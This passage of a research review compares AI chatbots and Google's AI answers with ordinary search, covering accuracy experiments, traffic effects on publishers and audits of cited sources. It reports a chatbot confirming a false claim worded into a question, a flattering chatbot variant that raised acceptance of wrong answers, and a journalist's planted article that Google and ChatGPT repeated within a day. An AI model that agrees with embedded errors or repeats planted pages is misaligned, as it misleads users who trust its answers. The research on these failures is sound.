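A chatbot answering from memory did worst when people used it to check someone else's statement. One statement in the experiment by Xu, Feng and Chen was that the 2009 United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen took place between 7 and 15 December. It ended on 18 December. When the researchers pasted the statement into GPT-3.5 and asked whether it was true, the reply confirmed it and repeated the wrong dates. When they asked when the conference was held, the reply gave the right dates. The wording of the first question led the model to agree with the error.

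In the chatbot group, 34 of 48 participants (70.8%) marked the statement as true. The researchers called this over-reliance and thought the tool's convenience made people less inclined to check. The rules of the experiment also contributed, because participants could not open web pages. They could check only by asking the chatbot again in neutral words, which few people would think to do. The result therefore applies to people who have only the chatbot.

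GPT-3.5 was also inconsistent about another statement, on the emissions cut the United States had offered. Some of its replies identified the figure as wrong but did not give the right one.

When someone asks a chatbot to check a claim, the question already contains a possible answer for the model to agree with, unlike a simple lookup such as asking for the first woman in space. If the claim is mostly true, as the Copenhagen one was, a confirming reply looks reasonable. People using the search tool had to find the dates themselves and could see that they did not match. More educated people did better with the search tool, while education made no difference to the chatbot group's scores.

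Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) compared explanations from ChatGPT with passages from Wikipedia as aids for checking claims. According to the summary in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), people with ChatGPT were faster and about as accurate overall, but less accurate when its explanation was wrong. Their overall accuracy looks better than the chatbot group's score in the Copenhagen experiment, but the two results are compatible. In an overall average, the claims that ChatGPT explained correctly can offset those on which it misled people.

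### Open-ended questions

For browsing tasks, Zubair and colleagues used questions with no single answer, such as how to train for a first marathon or start a vegetable garden. People took 204 seconds with Copilot and 227 with Google, again a difference within the range of chance. Mental effort was lower with Copilot (36.0) than with Google (43.8), the reverse of the fact-finding result, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. One would expect this reversal between the two kinds of task, but a study of 24 people, 21 of them men, can only suggest it.

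People also wrote longer opening requests to Copilot than to Google on the browsing tasks, averaging 15 words compared with about 8. Several participants said that more context improves a chatbot's results, while extra words make a search engine's results worse.

Other comparisons found that chatbots took less effort on broad tasks too. In *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning* (2025), people spent a smaller share of their time browsing and opened fewer documents with Bing's Copilot than with ordinary Bing. They also needed to plan their searches less with Copilot, particularly on unfamiliar subjects. One participant described getting tired on ordinary Bing while still looking for an overview.

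We can learn little about correctness from these experiments. Zubair and colleagues measured request length, time, mental effort and pupil size, but did not assess what people had learned about marathons. An overview can leave out an important option even if every sentence in it is true, as in Shah and Bender's example of the tenant, and a questionnaire on effort would not reveal the omission.

The interviews also suggested a way to combine the tools. A person who doesn't know the name of something can describe it to a chatbot, learn the term and then search for it. Someone who typed "back stretching machine" could learn the word "traction" this way and then find the Cochrane review.

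### Liking is weak evidence of a good answer

*How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared Bing Chat, a chatbot with search, with ordinary Bing on three types of task. Bing Chat reduced effort and improved the experience, and people found it no less credible. According to Yazan and colleagues, people were more satisfied with Bing Chat on all 24 tasks in the experiment. They also felt more successful with it, although their actual results were no better.

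In the vehicle experiment, more than half of the chatbot group had received wrong information on the last pair, yet the group rated its results as reliable as the search group did. In a study of health questions by Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler, people could use chat and web search side by side. Kilian (2025) reports in *Full Paper at CHIIR 2025*, a University of Regensburg news post, that chat felt easy but often made people more confident in incorrect results. Yazan and colleagues report that some participants trusted chat's answers because they "sounded reasonable".

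People do not always prefer the chatbot, though. In the experiment by Kaiser and colleagues, participants did better with ChatGPT but still preferred Google, and preference for ChatGPT depended more on personality. By contrast, the 120 people who used both tools for everyday learning tasks in *From Search to Dialogue* (Schätzle, Walenta and colleagues, 2026) had a better experience with ChatGPT and were more satisfied with it.

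The difference may come partly from what the researchers asked. People can rate a tool after using it for a few minutes, but the tool they say they prefer also reflects years of habit. Most of the people Zubair and colleagues interviewed called a search engine their default, often simply because they had always used one. Ratings from tasks set by a researcher are also poor evidence of what people choose for their own questions. Field experiments on Google test that choice more directly.

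### What newer models change

Most of the error rates in these experiments are out of date. Xu, Feng and Chen used GPT-3.5, and Spatharioti and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-3, all without web search. The vehicle experiments ran in spring 2023, before researchers could connect a chatbot with search to their own software. Today's chatbots can look up the dates of a conference or the cargo space of a 4Runner, and would probably get both right. Newer models have also replaced those used in the later experiments with Bing Chat, Copilot and ChatGPT.

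Yazan and colleagues found direct evidence of the improvement while preparing their experiment. They wanted hard questions for a chatbot with search, so they looked in Search Arena, a public collection in which people compare replies from two AI systems that search the web. They planned to use questions for which people had marked both replies as bad, but current models answered most of these correctly, and the researchers kept only one. It asked which global investment firm had recently committed a $5 billion fund to India in 2025. No firm had, but several had done something similar.

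They wrote five more questions in the same style, in which sources conflict or one word changes the answer. French Guiana has more forest per person than any country, but it is a territory of France, so the correct answer at the time was Suriname. In a 2001 study, bottlenose dolphins became the first animals other than primates shown to recognise themselves in a mirror, but a better-known 2006 study led many websites to credit elephants. Chatbots had trouble with such details even when they searched the web.

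The experiment had 199 participants, who answered the six questions with help from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Each question page already displayed the chatbot's answer, with working links, and the researchers made the answer wrong half the time. People could question the chatbot further, click a button that opened Google, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

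People still relied too much on the chatbot when they were free to check its answers. After allowing for other factors, their odds of answering correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. People who trusted chatbots more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Others rejected correct answers because they assumed the question was too hard for a chatbot. In the formula, better models raise p, but a_wrong can stay low even when people can search the whole web.

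Opening ordinary web pages had no measurable effect on accuracy, but people who consulted other AI tools did better. These results need caution because the researchers used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer to each question, so people who checked on Google were likely to find the same mistake. People also chose their own sources, and those who consulted several AI tools may have differed in other ways. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have done better with ranked search alone.

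Half of the participants saw a friendly version of the chatbot that used emojis and opened with praise for the question. They agreed with wrong answers more often than those who saw the neutral version, although few people mentioned the tone when they explained how they had decided what to trust.

Whether people checked depended mostly on the person and hardly at all on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never opened one. Participants reached about 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited through the chatbot's own links.

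## Who uses AI answers, and whether people miss them when they are removed

People at home choose their own questions and tools, whereas researchers chose both in the laboratory comparisons, but Google still decides when to show an AI Overview. Surveys and browsing records show how many people use AI answers and what they still use ordinary search for. In 2026, two research teams each altered Google's pages on the computers of about a thousand people, so that some saw no AI answers and others saw little else.

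### How many people use AI answers

In June 2026, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, reported that about half of American adults use chatbots and 60% read AI summaries. Reading a summary is weaker evidence of a preference than using a chatbot, because people have to open a chatbot, while Google places a summary above the links whether or not they want it. People who like AI answers commonly say the answers are quick, pull information together and explain it clearly. Laboratory experiments support the claim about speed most strongly for comparisons, where a chatbot halved the time, and least for single facts.

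The web analytics firm Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google (Southern, 2026, *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*). That figure doesn't show how people divide their questions between the two, since it includes both people who tried ChatGPT once and people who now ask it most of their questions.

ChatGPT has become a large search service. In November 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT's search volume was one-fifth of Google's, counting only requests that triggered a web search. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) note in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* that the news report of this claim gave no source for the Google figure. That August, the European Commission had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which brings it under the strictest duties of the EU's Digital Services Act.

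### Whether ChatGPT replaces ordinary searches

Shi and colleagues studied which pages US households opened on desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025, using records from Comscore, an audience-measurement firm. The share of active households that visited ChatGPT in a month rose from 4.6% to a peak of nearly 8%, while the share that visited Google stayed near 49%. The records leave out phones and are more than a year old, so they understate today's use, but they follow the same households across ChatGPT and the search engines.

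The researchers first compared 1,008 households that began to use ChatGPT regularly with households that started later. Before using ChatGPT regularly, the 1,008 households made about 35 searches a week on Google, Bing and Yahoo. In their first four weeks with it, they made about nine more a week than expected from the comparison households. Their searching then declined, and after 20 to 30 weeks they made about 14 fewer a week, a fall of 39%.

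Households choose when to start using ChatGPT, which makes the fall in their Google use hard to interpret. Someone who begins a job search may start using ChatGPT and use Google more in the same month, then use both less once the job search ends. Their Google use would fall even if ChatGPT had not replaced any of it.

OpenAI's rollout gave the researchers a better test. On 5 February 2025, the company opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account, on a date that no household had chosen. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that had already used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Google's Gemini chatbot but not ChatGPT. They measured the effect as

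effect = (T_after − T_before) − (C_after − C_before)

where T is the weekly number of searches in the ChatGPT households and C is the number in the Gemini households. Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as a seasonal dip in searching. The researchers also split the households by how much they had searched before the change.

| Households | Change in ChatGPT sessions per week | Change in ordinary searches per week |
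|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 | 0.0 |
| Those that had searched less | +0.11 | −3.7 |
| Those that had searched more | +0.13 | +2.9, which could be chance |

In an earlier version of the paper, wider access cut traditional searches by 9.4%, as PPC Land reported. The November 2026 version no longer shows an overall fall. Its average estimated change is zero, but that estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a rise or fall of nearly four searches a week. The clearest result is the 36% fall among households that had searched less.

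However, the lighter searchers gained only about one ChatGPT session every nine weeks while making almost four fewer searches every week, which is more than 30 fewer searches for each extra session. One conversation can replace several searches, but is unlikely to replace 30. Comscore's records probably miss much of the new use, because this test concerns people without accounts and the records contain very few of their conversations. Some of the drop in searches may also have another cause.

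The records give some idea of what people still use ordinary search for. People were more likely to visit reference sites and software tools around a ChatGPT session than around a Google search, and less likely to visit news, games or adult sites. After the February change, visits from search engines to software tools fell by an estimated 46% and visits to brands' own shops and product pages by 27%, while visits to social media did not measurably change. Shi and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can do a calculation or answer a question about a product, but people still have to go to YouTube to watch a video or to Reddit to join a discussion. This explanation is plausible, but both estimated falls were smaller under a second statistical method, which could not distinguish them from zero.

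### Two weeks without AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026) removed AI answers in the experiment they describe in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. Browsing records alone can't show whether people would miss the answers, because the people in them still had the answers. In January 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans through Prolific whose main search engine was Google and main browser was Chrome. Participants installed a browser extension, which checked their previous 20 days of browsing and accepted only people who had visited Google at least ten times and at least 25 different websites. The 1,065 who qualified took part in the two-week study, and those who kept the extension installed throughout earned a bonus.

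The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. For 396 people, Google worked as usual. For 374, the extension deleted each AI Overview as the results page loaded and moved the links up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. The final sample was smaller than the target of about 1,500 people that Agarwal and Sen had registered in advance.

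Google produced an overview for about 42% of the searches. That is three times the share Xu and colleagues found for trending searches, but lower than the share they found for searches phrased as questions. People's own searches evidently include more questions than trending searches do.

On searches that would normally show an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 organic clicks (clicks on unpaid links to outside websites) per search, while people for whom the extension hid it made 0.61. Zero-click searches, which end without a visit to any outside website, made up 72% of searches with the overview and 54% without it. These figures come from the April draft. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen give revised results, in which overviews reduced organic clicks by 39.8% and made zero-click searches 34.5% more common.

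The 34.5% increase is relative, not in percentage points, and both figures apply only to searches that triggered an overview. Across all searches in the April draft, people made about a fifth fewer organic clicks per search with overviews (0.52) than without (0.64).

When a search triggered no overview, the extension changed nothing on the page, and clicks were nearly the same in the two groups, at 0.63 and 0.66. Hiding overviews also made no measurable difference to how often people searched or clicked on advertisements. The reduction in organic clicks therefore almost certainly comes from the overviews.

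Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of overviews appeared. The first ordinary link got 0.12 clicks per search below a top-of-page overview and 0.23 without one. Overviews further down the page made no difference to clicks. But Google chooses where each overview goes and may put it lower when people want a particular website anyway, so moving every overview down might not restore all the clicks.

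After the two weeks, the researchers paid the bonus and then asked participants about their experience, telling them their answers would not affect their pay. People with and without overviews gave Google the same average ratings for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding things, all about 4 out of 5. In both groups, more than 95% had noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. None of those who were unsure guessed what the extension did.

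The experiment covered only desktop computers, which have more room than phones to show links below an overview. It also ended in February 2026, before fully expanded overviews appeared in August. People would probably be more likely to notice if those were removed.

### AI Mode for every search

People who got AI Mode for every search reacted strongly. Many more of them uninstalled the extension than in the other two groups, and some installed another extension that forces Google to show a plain page of links. Those who stayed to the end gave Google lower ratings and clicked on fewer outside websites:

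| | Google as usual | Overviews hidden | AI Mode only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 396 | 374 | 295 |
| Organic clicks per search | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Zero-click searches | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Ratings for satisfaction, quality and ease, out of 5 | 4.0 to 4.1 | 4.0 to 4.1 | 2.9 to 3.2 |

Agarwal and Sen counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search and added up all its clicks. This favours AI Mode in the comparison, but AI Mode still produced the fewest clicks. They call their AI Mode results exploratory because so many people left that group.

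Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and colleagues reached similar conclusions in *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*, a field experiment with 1,100 people published in August 2026. Lazuk (2026) lists the main results in *Examining New Research*. When the researchers removed both AI Overviews and AI Mode, the share of searches that led to a click on an outside website rose by 8.8 percentage points. Agarwal and Sen's figures imply a similar rise of 10 points, from 40% to 50%.

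Dobler (2026) reports in *Studie* that click-through rate fell by 18.8 points in another group, which had only AI Mode for one week. The fall was about 10 points in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, but that figure leaves out the people who had quit and counts several questions as one search. Either could make the figure smaller.

In Wang and colleagues' study, people with only AI Mode also trusted the information they found on Google less and felt less able to steer their own search. They rated the results as less useful and less relevant, and complained that AI Mode drew on too narrow a range of sources and made it hard to reach a particular website. They started fewer search sessions but spent longer on each, and they did not ask more conversational questions. The share who used Bing, DuckDuckGo or Yahoo rose by 11.2 points, so some went elsewhere for a page of links.

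### Why people like AI answers in a test but don't miss them at home

Economists distinguish stated preferences (what people say they want) from revealed preferences (what their choices show). The two are hard to reconcile here. In most laboratory experiments, people rated a chatbot above a search engine, and half of American adults choose to use chatbots. Yet people who lost AI Overviews were just as satisfied, and people who got only AI Mode were much less satisfied.

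Part of the answer is that an overview saves much less work in daily life than a chatbot saves in an experiment. Over two weeks, people without overviews made about 7.6 more organic clicks from the affected searches than people who had them, or roughly one extra page every two days. If each visit takes a minute, overviews saved less than eight minutes in two weeks, minus the time spent reading them. Participants in the experiment by Xu, Feng and Chen saved more than seven minutes with a chatbot in a single sitting. Many of them would notice that, but few people would notice an extra half-minute a day.

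The two kinds of study also compare different things. Laboratory participants mostly used either a chatbot or a list of links, while people without AI Overviews still had the rest of Google's page, including its short facts. Google chooses when an overview appears, so these people lost only answers they had not specifically asked for. Those who like AI answers could still open ChatGPT in another tab, which may have made the loss matter less to them.

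The survey may also have missed a small benefit. The researchers asked people to rate Google as a whole, although overviews appear for only 42% of searches. If an overview makes a search half a point better on a five-point scale, and people average over all their searches, the overall rating rises by only 0.42 × 0.5, or about 0.2 points. With some 300 people answering in each group, and ratings that typically vary by about a point between people, the experiment could easily miss a difference of that size.

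The survey would almost certainly have detected a benefit from overviews as large as the chatbot's in the laboratory, though it could have missed a small one. In the vehicle experiment, people rated the chatbot 1.3 points above the search engine. The same advantage on 42% of searches would raise the overall rating by more than half a point, and the same survey questions showed a drop of about one point for AI Mode.

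Participants rated AI Mode low in large part because they had to use it for every query. Many searches are just a way to reach a known website, such as a bank's or an airline's, and a conversation gets in the way. Participants' complaints about reaching particular sites fit this explanation. Outside an experiment, people can use AI Mode for open-ended questions and the ordinary page for simple look-ups. So the low ratings are good evidence against replacing the results page entirely, but they don't show how much people like AI Mode when they choose it.

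Habit probably matters too, but these experiments can't separate it from the quality of the tool. People who have used a list of links for 20 years may dislike any replacement in the first week, and two weeks is too short to tell whether their ratings would recover. Habit could also help explain why nobody missed the overviews, since hiding them brought back a page people already knew how to use. A test lasting several months, with weekly ratings, could show whether the dislike of AI Mode fades.

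About as many people left the study early in the group without overviews as in the group with ordinary Google, so early departures can't explain why the two groups gave equal ratings. In the AI Mode group, the people who disliked it most had probably left before the final survey, so its true average rating is probably even lower than the average in the survey.

However, the researchers accepted only people whose main search engine was Google, which excluded anyone who had already moved most of their questions to ChatGPT. The experiment shows how much people who still rely on Google value overviews. It may understate how much people in general value AI answers, because those who value them most may not have taken part.

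Clicks also don't show why someone stopped after reading an overview. They may have found what they needed, which search researchers call "good abandonment", but they may also have stopped because the overview pushed the links off the screen, or because they accepted a wrong answer. People who reported being more comfortable with AI tools had a larger drop in clicks when overviews appeared, which suggests that at least some of them were deliberately relying on the summary. Participants over 37 also had a larger drop than younger ones. Agarwal and Sen found no such difference between men and women, and no reliable difference between people who trusted AI information more and those who trusted it less.

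The best explanation for why nobody missed the overviews seems to be that the saving was small and people could still ask a chatbot when they wanted to. AI Mode got poor ratings mostly because people had to use it for everything, and partly because of habit. Neither result contradicts the laboratory findings, which are about people with a demanding question and an assigned tool.

### Lost visits to the sources

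Before either experiment, Google argued that its AI features benefit both users and websites. In August, Reid (2025) wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that people were happier with search and were searching more than ever. Google described the total number of clicks it sends to websites as "relatively stable". It argued that overviews lead people to ask questions they would not have asked before, and that those who do click are more interested in the page.

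The experiments do not support the parts of this argument that they can test. People with overviews searched no more often than people without them. Agarwal and Sen's revised paper also found that, with and without overviews, people who clicked through to a website spent about the same time there, left straight away about as often, and were equally likely to return to the search page, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*. Google's claim about growth in searching is harder to test this way, because a two-week experiment can't detect a change in the kinds of questions people learn to ask over a year or more. But total clicks can stay stable even if overviews reduce clicks per search, if the number of searches grows for other reasons.

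Chatbots send readers to websites even less often. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Design doesn't explain the whole gap, because people bring different tasks to the two and many ChatGPT sessions involve no web search. The gap persisted when the researchers compared sessions in the same household, amid the same kind of browsing. The share of visits that went to ad-supported websites was 27.5 percentage points lower from ChatGPT than from Google, while the share that went to reference sites was higher.

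AI answers don't have to draw readers away from a publisher, because a newspaper that summarises its own articles keeps readers on its own site instead of Google's. In late 2024, The Washington Post ran a randomised test of AI answers in its site search before launching them publicly. Of 37,561 readers, 10,922 saw an AI answer above the usual results, with links to up to five of the newspaper's articles. According to *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), the feature "diversifies collective attention" and raises "shared information consumption".

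The evidence on clicks came too late for the US case against Google. In September 2025, Amit Mehta, the judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised search, declined to give publishers a way to keep their content out of its AI products, because no publisher had testified. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, argues that the experiment by Agarwal and Sen now provides the missing evidence for regulators in the EU, Britain, Brazil and India, who are all examining Google's AI search. Agarwal and Sen, however, say that their results don't establish a breach of competition law. They also doubt that letting publishers opt out would help much, since a site that withholds its content would still appear below an overview written from other sites. They discuss alternatives, including more prominent links and payments to publishers.

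The effect of AI answers on websites' total traffic is less certain than their effect on a single search. The best estimate for a single site comes from *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026), which compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages, whose readers had presumably not yet seen overviews. It estimated that overviews had reduced traffic to the English articles by about 15%. Something else that affected only English readers could account for part of that difference, but the figure is in line with the loss of about a fifth of clicks per search in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. For commercial publishers, Xu and colleagues cite a trade-association survey in which visits from Google fell by a median of 10% year on year over eight weeks in mid-2025. Some sites lost much more, such as the travel blog The Planet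 D, whose traffic fell by 90% before it closed. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, but AI Overviews only arrived in the United States in May 2024, so they can't explain the whole decline.

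## Which pages an AI answer draws on

Most people who read an AI answer never open the pages behind it, so what they learn depends largely on which pages the software picked. The software may filter out search spam and sales pages, or it may only hide them by working their claims into a tidy paragraph. Several research teams have compared the links in AI answers with ordinary search results for the same questions, which gives some idea of how much the software filters.

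### How the software picks pages

Some chatbots rarely search the web. In the study by Kirsten and colleagues, the GPT-4o setup that chooses whether to search typically gave no links. On the same 4,706 queries, a version that always searches used an average of four web pages, Gemini used nine, and Sonar, a model from the AI search company Perplexity, used 14. The GPT-4o setup that chooses whether to search did so more often for trending topics, but covered 51% of the points that the researchers' software identified for each topic. The version that always searches covered 72%, and Google's ordinary list of results covered 67%.

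When a chatbot turns one question into several searches, it can find pages that rank low for the user's wording. A page about traction for sciatica may be far down the results for "Does traction help low back pain?" but near the top for a narrower search about sciatica. The software also needs passages to write from, so it may choose a page that answers in one clear sentence over a more thorough page that takes ten paragraphs to reach the answer. This second explanation is only a plausible guess, because search companies don't publish how they weigh such things.

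An ordinary results page lists about ten links whatever the question, while the number in an AI Overview varies. In the data from Kirsten and colleagues, about 15% of overviews linked to two pages or fewer, mostly for short factual questions such as a university's motto. For about 2% of queries, mostly open questions such as which jobs AI agents will replace, the overview drew on more than 30 pages.

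Many of the chosen pages come from websites that a user of the ordinary list would not have seen. On average, 53% of the websites behind an overview were missing from the first ten ordinary results, and 27% were missing from the first 100. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found a similar gap. Over two days in December 2025, they sent 11,500 queries to Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and measured the overlap between two lists of sources as

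J = (pages in both lists) / (pages in either list)

which is 0 when the lists share nothing and 1 when they are identical. Google's ordinary links and its overviews scored 0.18 on average. With about nine pages in each list, that is roughly three pages in common. Overviews and Gemini, both Google products, scored only 0.11, or about two pages.

Low overlap doesn't mean that either list is worse. The researchers also compared Google's links with Bing's for 100 queries, using an overlap measure that gives more weight to the top of each list. The two search engines scored 0.14, while Google's links and its own overviews scored 0.23 across the full set of queries.

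The sources of AI answers also vary more than ordinary search results. When Grossman and colleagues sent the same 100 queries twice at the same moment, the two sets of ordinary results had an overlap of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Small edits, such as changing "what is" to "what's", altered the sources of overviews much more than the ordinary links. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months and found that 45% of the ordinary links were the same, compared with 18% of those in overviews. Someone who asks a question again may therefore not find a source from the earlier answer.

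### Popular, official and Google-owned sites

Grossman and colleagues checked how many links led to the 1,000 most popular websites:

| | Google's ordinary links | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All links | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| First link only | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

Over all links, the overviews were close to the ordinary list, but they differed at the top, where people look most. Both AI products were less likely than the ordinary list to link to government and educational sites, and more likely to link to Google's own sites, especially YouTube. More visits to YouTube benefit Google's business, but the counts can't show whether Google intended this.

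The largest audit, *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), found the opposite pattern for popular sites. Overviews linked to the top 1,000 sites more often than ordinary results did, and to less visited sites less often. The audit covered 2.8 million searches, made by running 11,372 queries through Google as it appeared in seven countries in late 2024 and in 243 countries and territories in 2025.

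Part of the conflict may come from how the teams defined popularity. Aral and colleagues used a list from the network company Cisco, which counts how often devices look up each web address. Grossman and colleagues, like Kirsten and colleagues, used Tranco, a ranking designed for research. The studies also covered different mixes of countries and questions. Checking one set of links against both lists would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of list. For now, the evidence doesn't show that overviews as a whole strongly favour either big or small sites.

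Some well-known publishers are missing from Gemini's answers because they opted out. A website can use a setting called Google-Extended to tell Google not to use its pages to train Gemini or to support its answers. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters, The New York Times and Nature, that appeared regularly in ordinary results and overviews but never in Gemini's answers. All 21 had used the setting. Wiley, which publishes the Cochrane Library, is also among them, though the library has its own web address and may follow different rules.

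Google states that the setting does not affect overviews, but overviews also linked less often to sites that had used it, even after the researchers allowed for each site's popularity and subject. The cause is unclear. Refusals could also lower the average quality of the pages that remain available. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites that carry misinformation.

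### How credible the sources are

Two of the teams judged quality more directly, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that scores media outlets on failed fact checks, sourcing, transparency and one-sidedness. Aral and colleagues found that overviews linked to fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than ordinary results. Overviews also linked to fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones.

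The credibility result is less alarming than it sounds, because only about a fifth of the websites had a rating and the researchers counted medium credibility as low. The ratings cover media outlets, so we can learn little from them about whether an overview on back pain draws on a hospital or a clinic trying to sell something.

Grossman and colleagues asked Google Search and Gemini what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. About half of the sources had credibility ratings. Sources rated medium or low made up 10.6% of the sources in ordinary results, 11.4% in AI overviews and 15.0% in Gemini's answers. Low-rated sources alone made up less than 1% in all three. Gemini linked more often than Google Search to Fandom, which hosts wikis written by fans, and to Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI.

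Across the main set of queries, neither AI product was significantly more likely than ordinary search to cite sites in the worst categories, such as those with security threats. On this evidence, AI overviews filter out poor sources about as well as ordinary search does, and Gemini does somewhat worse.

Nobody can rate the sources of an answer that cites none. Aral and colleagues found that Google's AI answers included references 92% of the time in general but only 50% of the time on Covid. The share of Covid searches that got an AI answer rose from 1% in 2024 to 66% in 2025. The researchers link this rise to President Trump's January 2025 order against government pressure on platforms over misinformation, and call the change almost overnight. But their snapshots were taken months apart, so they can't show when or why Google changed its approach, and only 74 of the queries were about Covid.

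### Machine-written pages among the sources

AI-written pages are common in ranked results, and chatbots cite them too. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four chatbots 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, taken from real conversations with other AI search tools. The chatbots cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154 of them. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, classified about 16% of these as AI-written.

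| Chatbot | Average sources per answer | Share of its sources found to be AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 7.3% |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 9.4% |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 14.7% |
| Copilot | 8.4 | 27.8% |

The shares in the table are percentages of all the pages each chatbot cited, including some that the researchers could not read, so they are low compared with the overall 16%. The detector also missed about 31% of 105 recent articles from sites that journalists had reported as AI-written, while wrongly flagging none of 200 texts by people. Allaham and Diakopoulos therefore treat their results as a lower bound.

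These figures are not clearly worse than those for the ordinary web, where He and Govindan put the share at 13.6% of sites and Visokay and colleagues at about 24% of pages. The studies used different detectors, questions and dates, so we can't use the percentages to rank the systems. They do suggest that chatbots as a group draw on machine-written pages about as often as search returns them. The gap between ChatGPT and Copilot suggests that a company can do much better or worse than average.

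AI-written pages rarely came from the sites that chatbots cited most. The top 25 websites, which included Wikipedia and many government sites, supplied about 24% of all citations but only 2.9% of the AI-written pages. The rest of the AI-written pages came from thousands of other sites, most of which the chatbots cited only once. An AI-written page may be accurate, but if a model wrote it from memory, a reader who follows the link finds another model's unsourced answer and cannot trace the claim any further.

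### One answer from many pages

Aral and colleagues also measured how varied the content was. They used software that turns each piece of text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that two pieces with similar meanings get similar numbers. The variety of a results page is then

U = the average of (1 − similarity) over every pair of pieces

A piece was one extract for ordinary results and one sentence or bullet point for overviews. Overviews scored lower on every topic. The gap remained after the researchers had a program paraphrase a sample of both kinds of result in the same way, so the uniform style of AI answers does not fully explain it. But the score rises with any difference in meaning, useful or not. An extract from a shop selling traction tables would make a results page more varied without helping anyone decide whether traction works.

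Kirsten and colleagues instead counted the distinct points in each result and found smaller differences. Across their queries, the ordinary list covered 78% of the points and the AI systems covered between 71% and 78%. The first five ordinary results were usually enough for high coverage. The ordinary list did better on vague or ambiguous questions.

AI answers leave out more when sources disagree. The same researchers collected questions that could be answered with yes, no or something in between, and classified each ordinary search result and each AI answer. All ten ordinary results gave the same kind of answer for only 16% of the questions. Of the AI answers, 55% were a plain yes, 19% were a plain no and 26% were mixed.

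The AI Overview's position also changed for 17% of questions when the researchers asked again five minutes later. One overview stated that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, and the next stated that it does. A person who asked only once would have seen a confident answer and no sign of the other one.

### Pages written to influence AI answers

Website owners who used to write for search rankings now also adjust their pages so that chatbots and AI overviews cite them, a practice the trade calls generative engine optimisation (GEO). Grossman and colleagues doubt that it works reliably, because overviews and Gemini choose such different pages and their choices change from one run to the next.

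Sellers still have good reason to try to influence AI answers. Grossman and colleagues got an AI overview for 17% of plain product searches, such as "star lamp projector galaxy", but for 92% of questions such as which projector is best for a small room. Affiliate pages are also especially common in the ranked results for questions about the "best" product. The researchers note that AI answers to such questions rely heavily on third-party reviews, and suggest that small sellers invest in positive ones. Someone who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice if a seller paid for a review.

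In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily a planted page could change an AI answer by publishing an article on his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. He had also posted an article about traffic police who were good with hula hoops. When the interviewer searched for this during their conversation, an AI Overview described two of his invented officers.

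Almost nobody else had written about Germain's subjects, so the software had little to compare his pages with. The answer to a question like the one about traction, which many trials and hospital pages cover, should be much harder to influence. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take his title with her own article and failed. Germain thinks this was because several other pages already mentioned his claim, including his BBC article explaining that it was false.

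Germain also found AI answers that drew on a company's fake study of its own medical product, and others that took financial advice from sponsored articles. He described research in which ChatGPT was asked for the best of something and, in about 44% of cases, cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. A list of search results can include the same post, but it shows the company's name next to the claim.

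Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew of the problem and were working on it. On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Its definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate AI answers. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* linked the wording to Germain's test, though Google said it was only clarifying rules it already enforced. The policy doesn't show how often Google catches pages that break it.

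### Advertisements in ChatGPT

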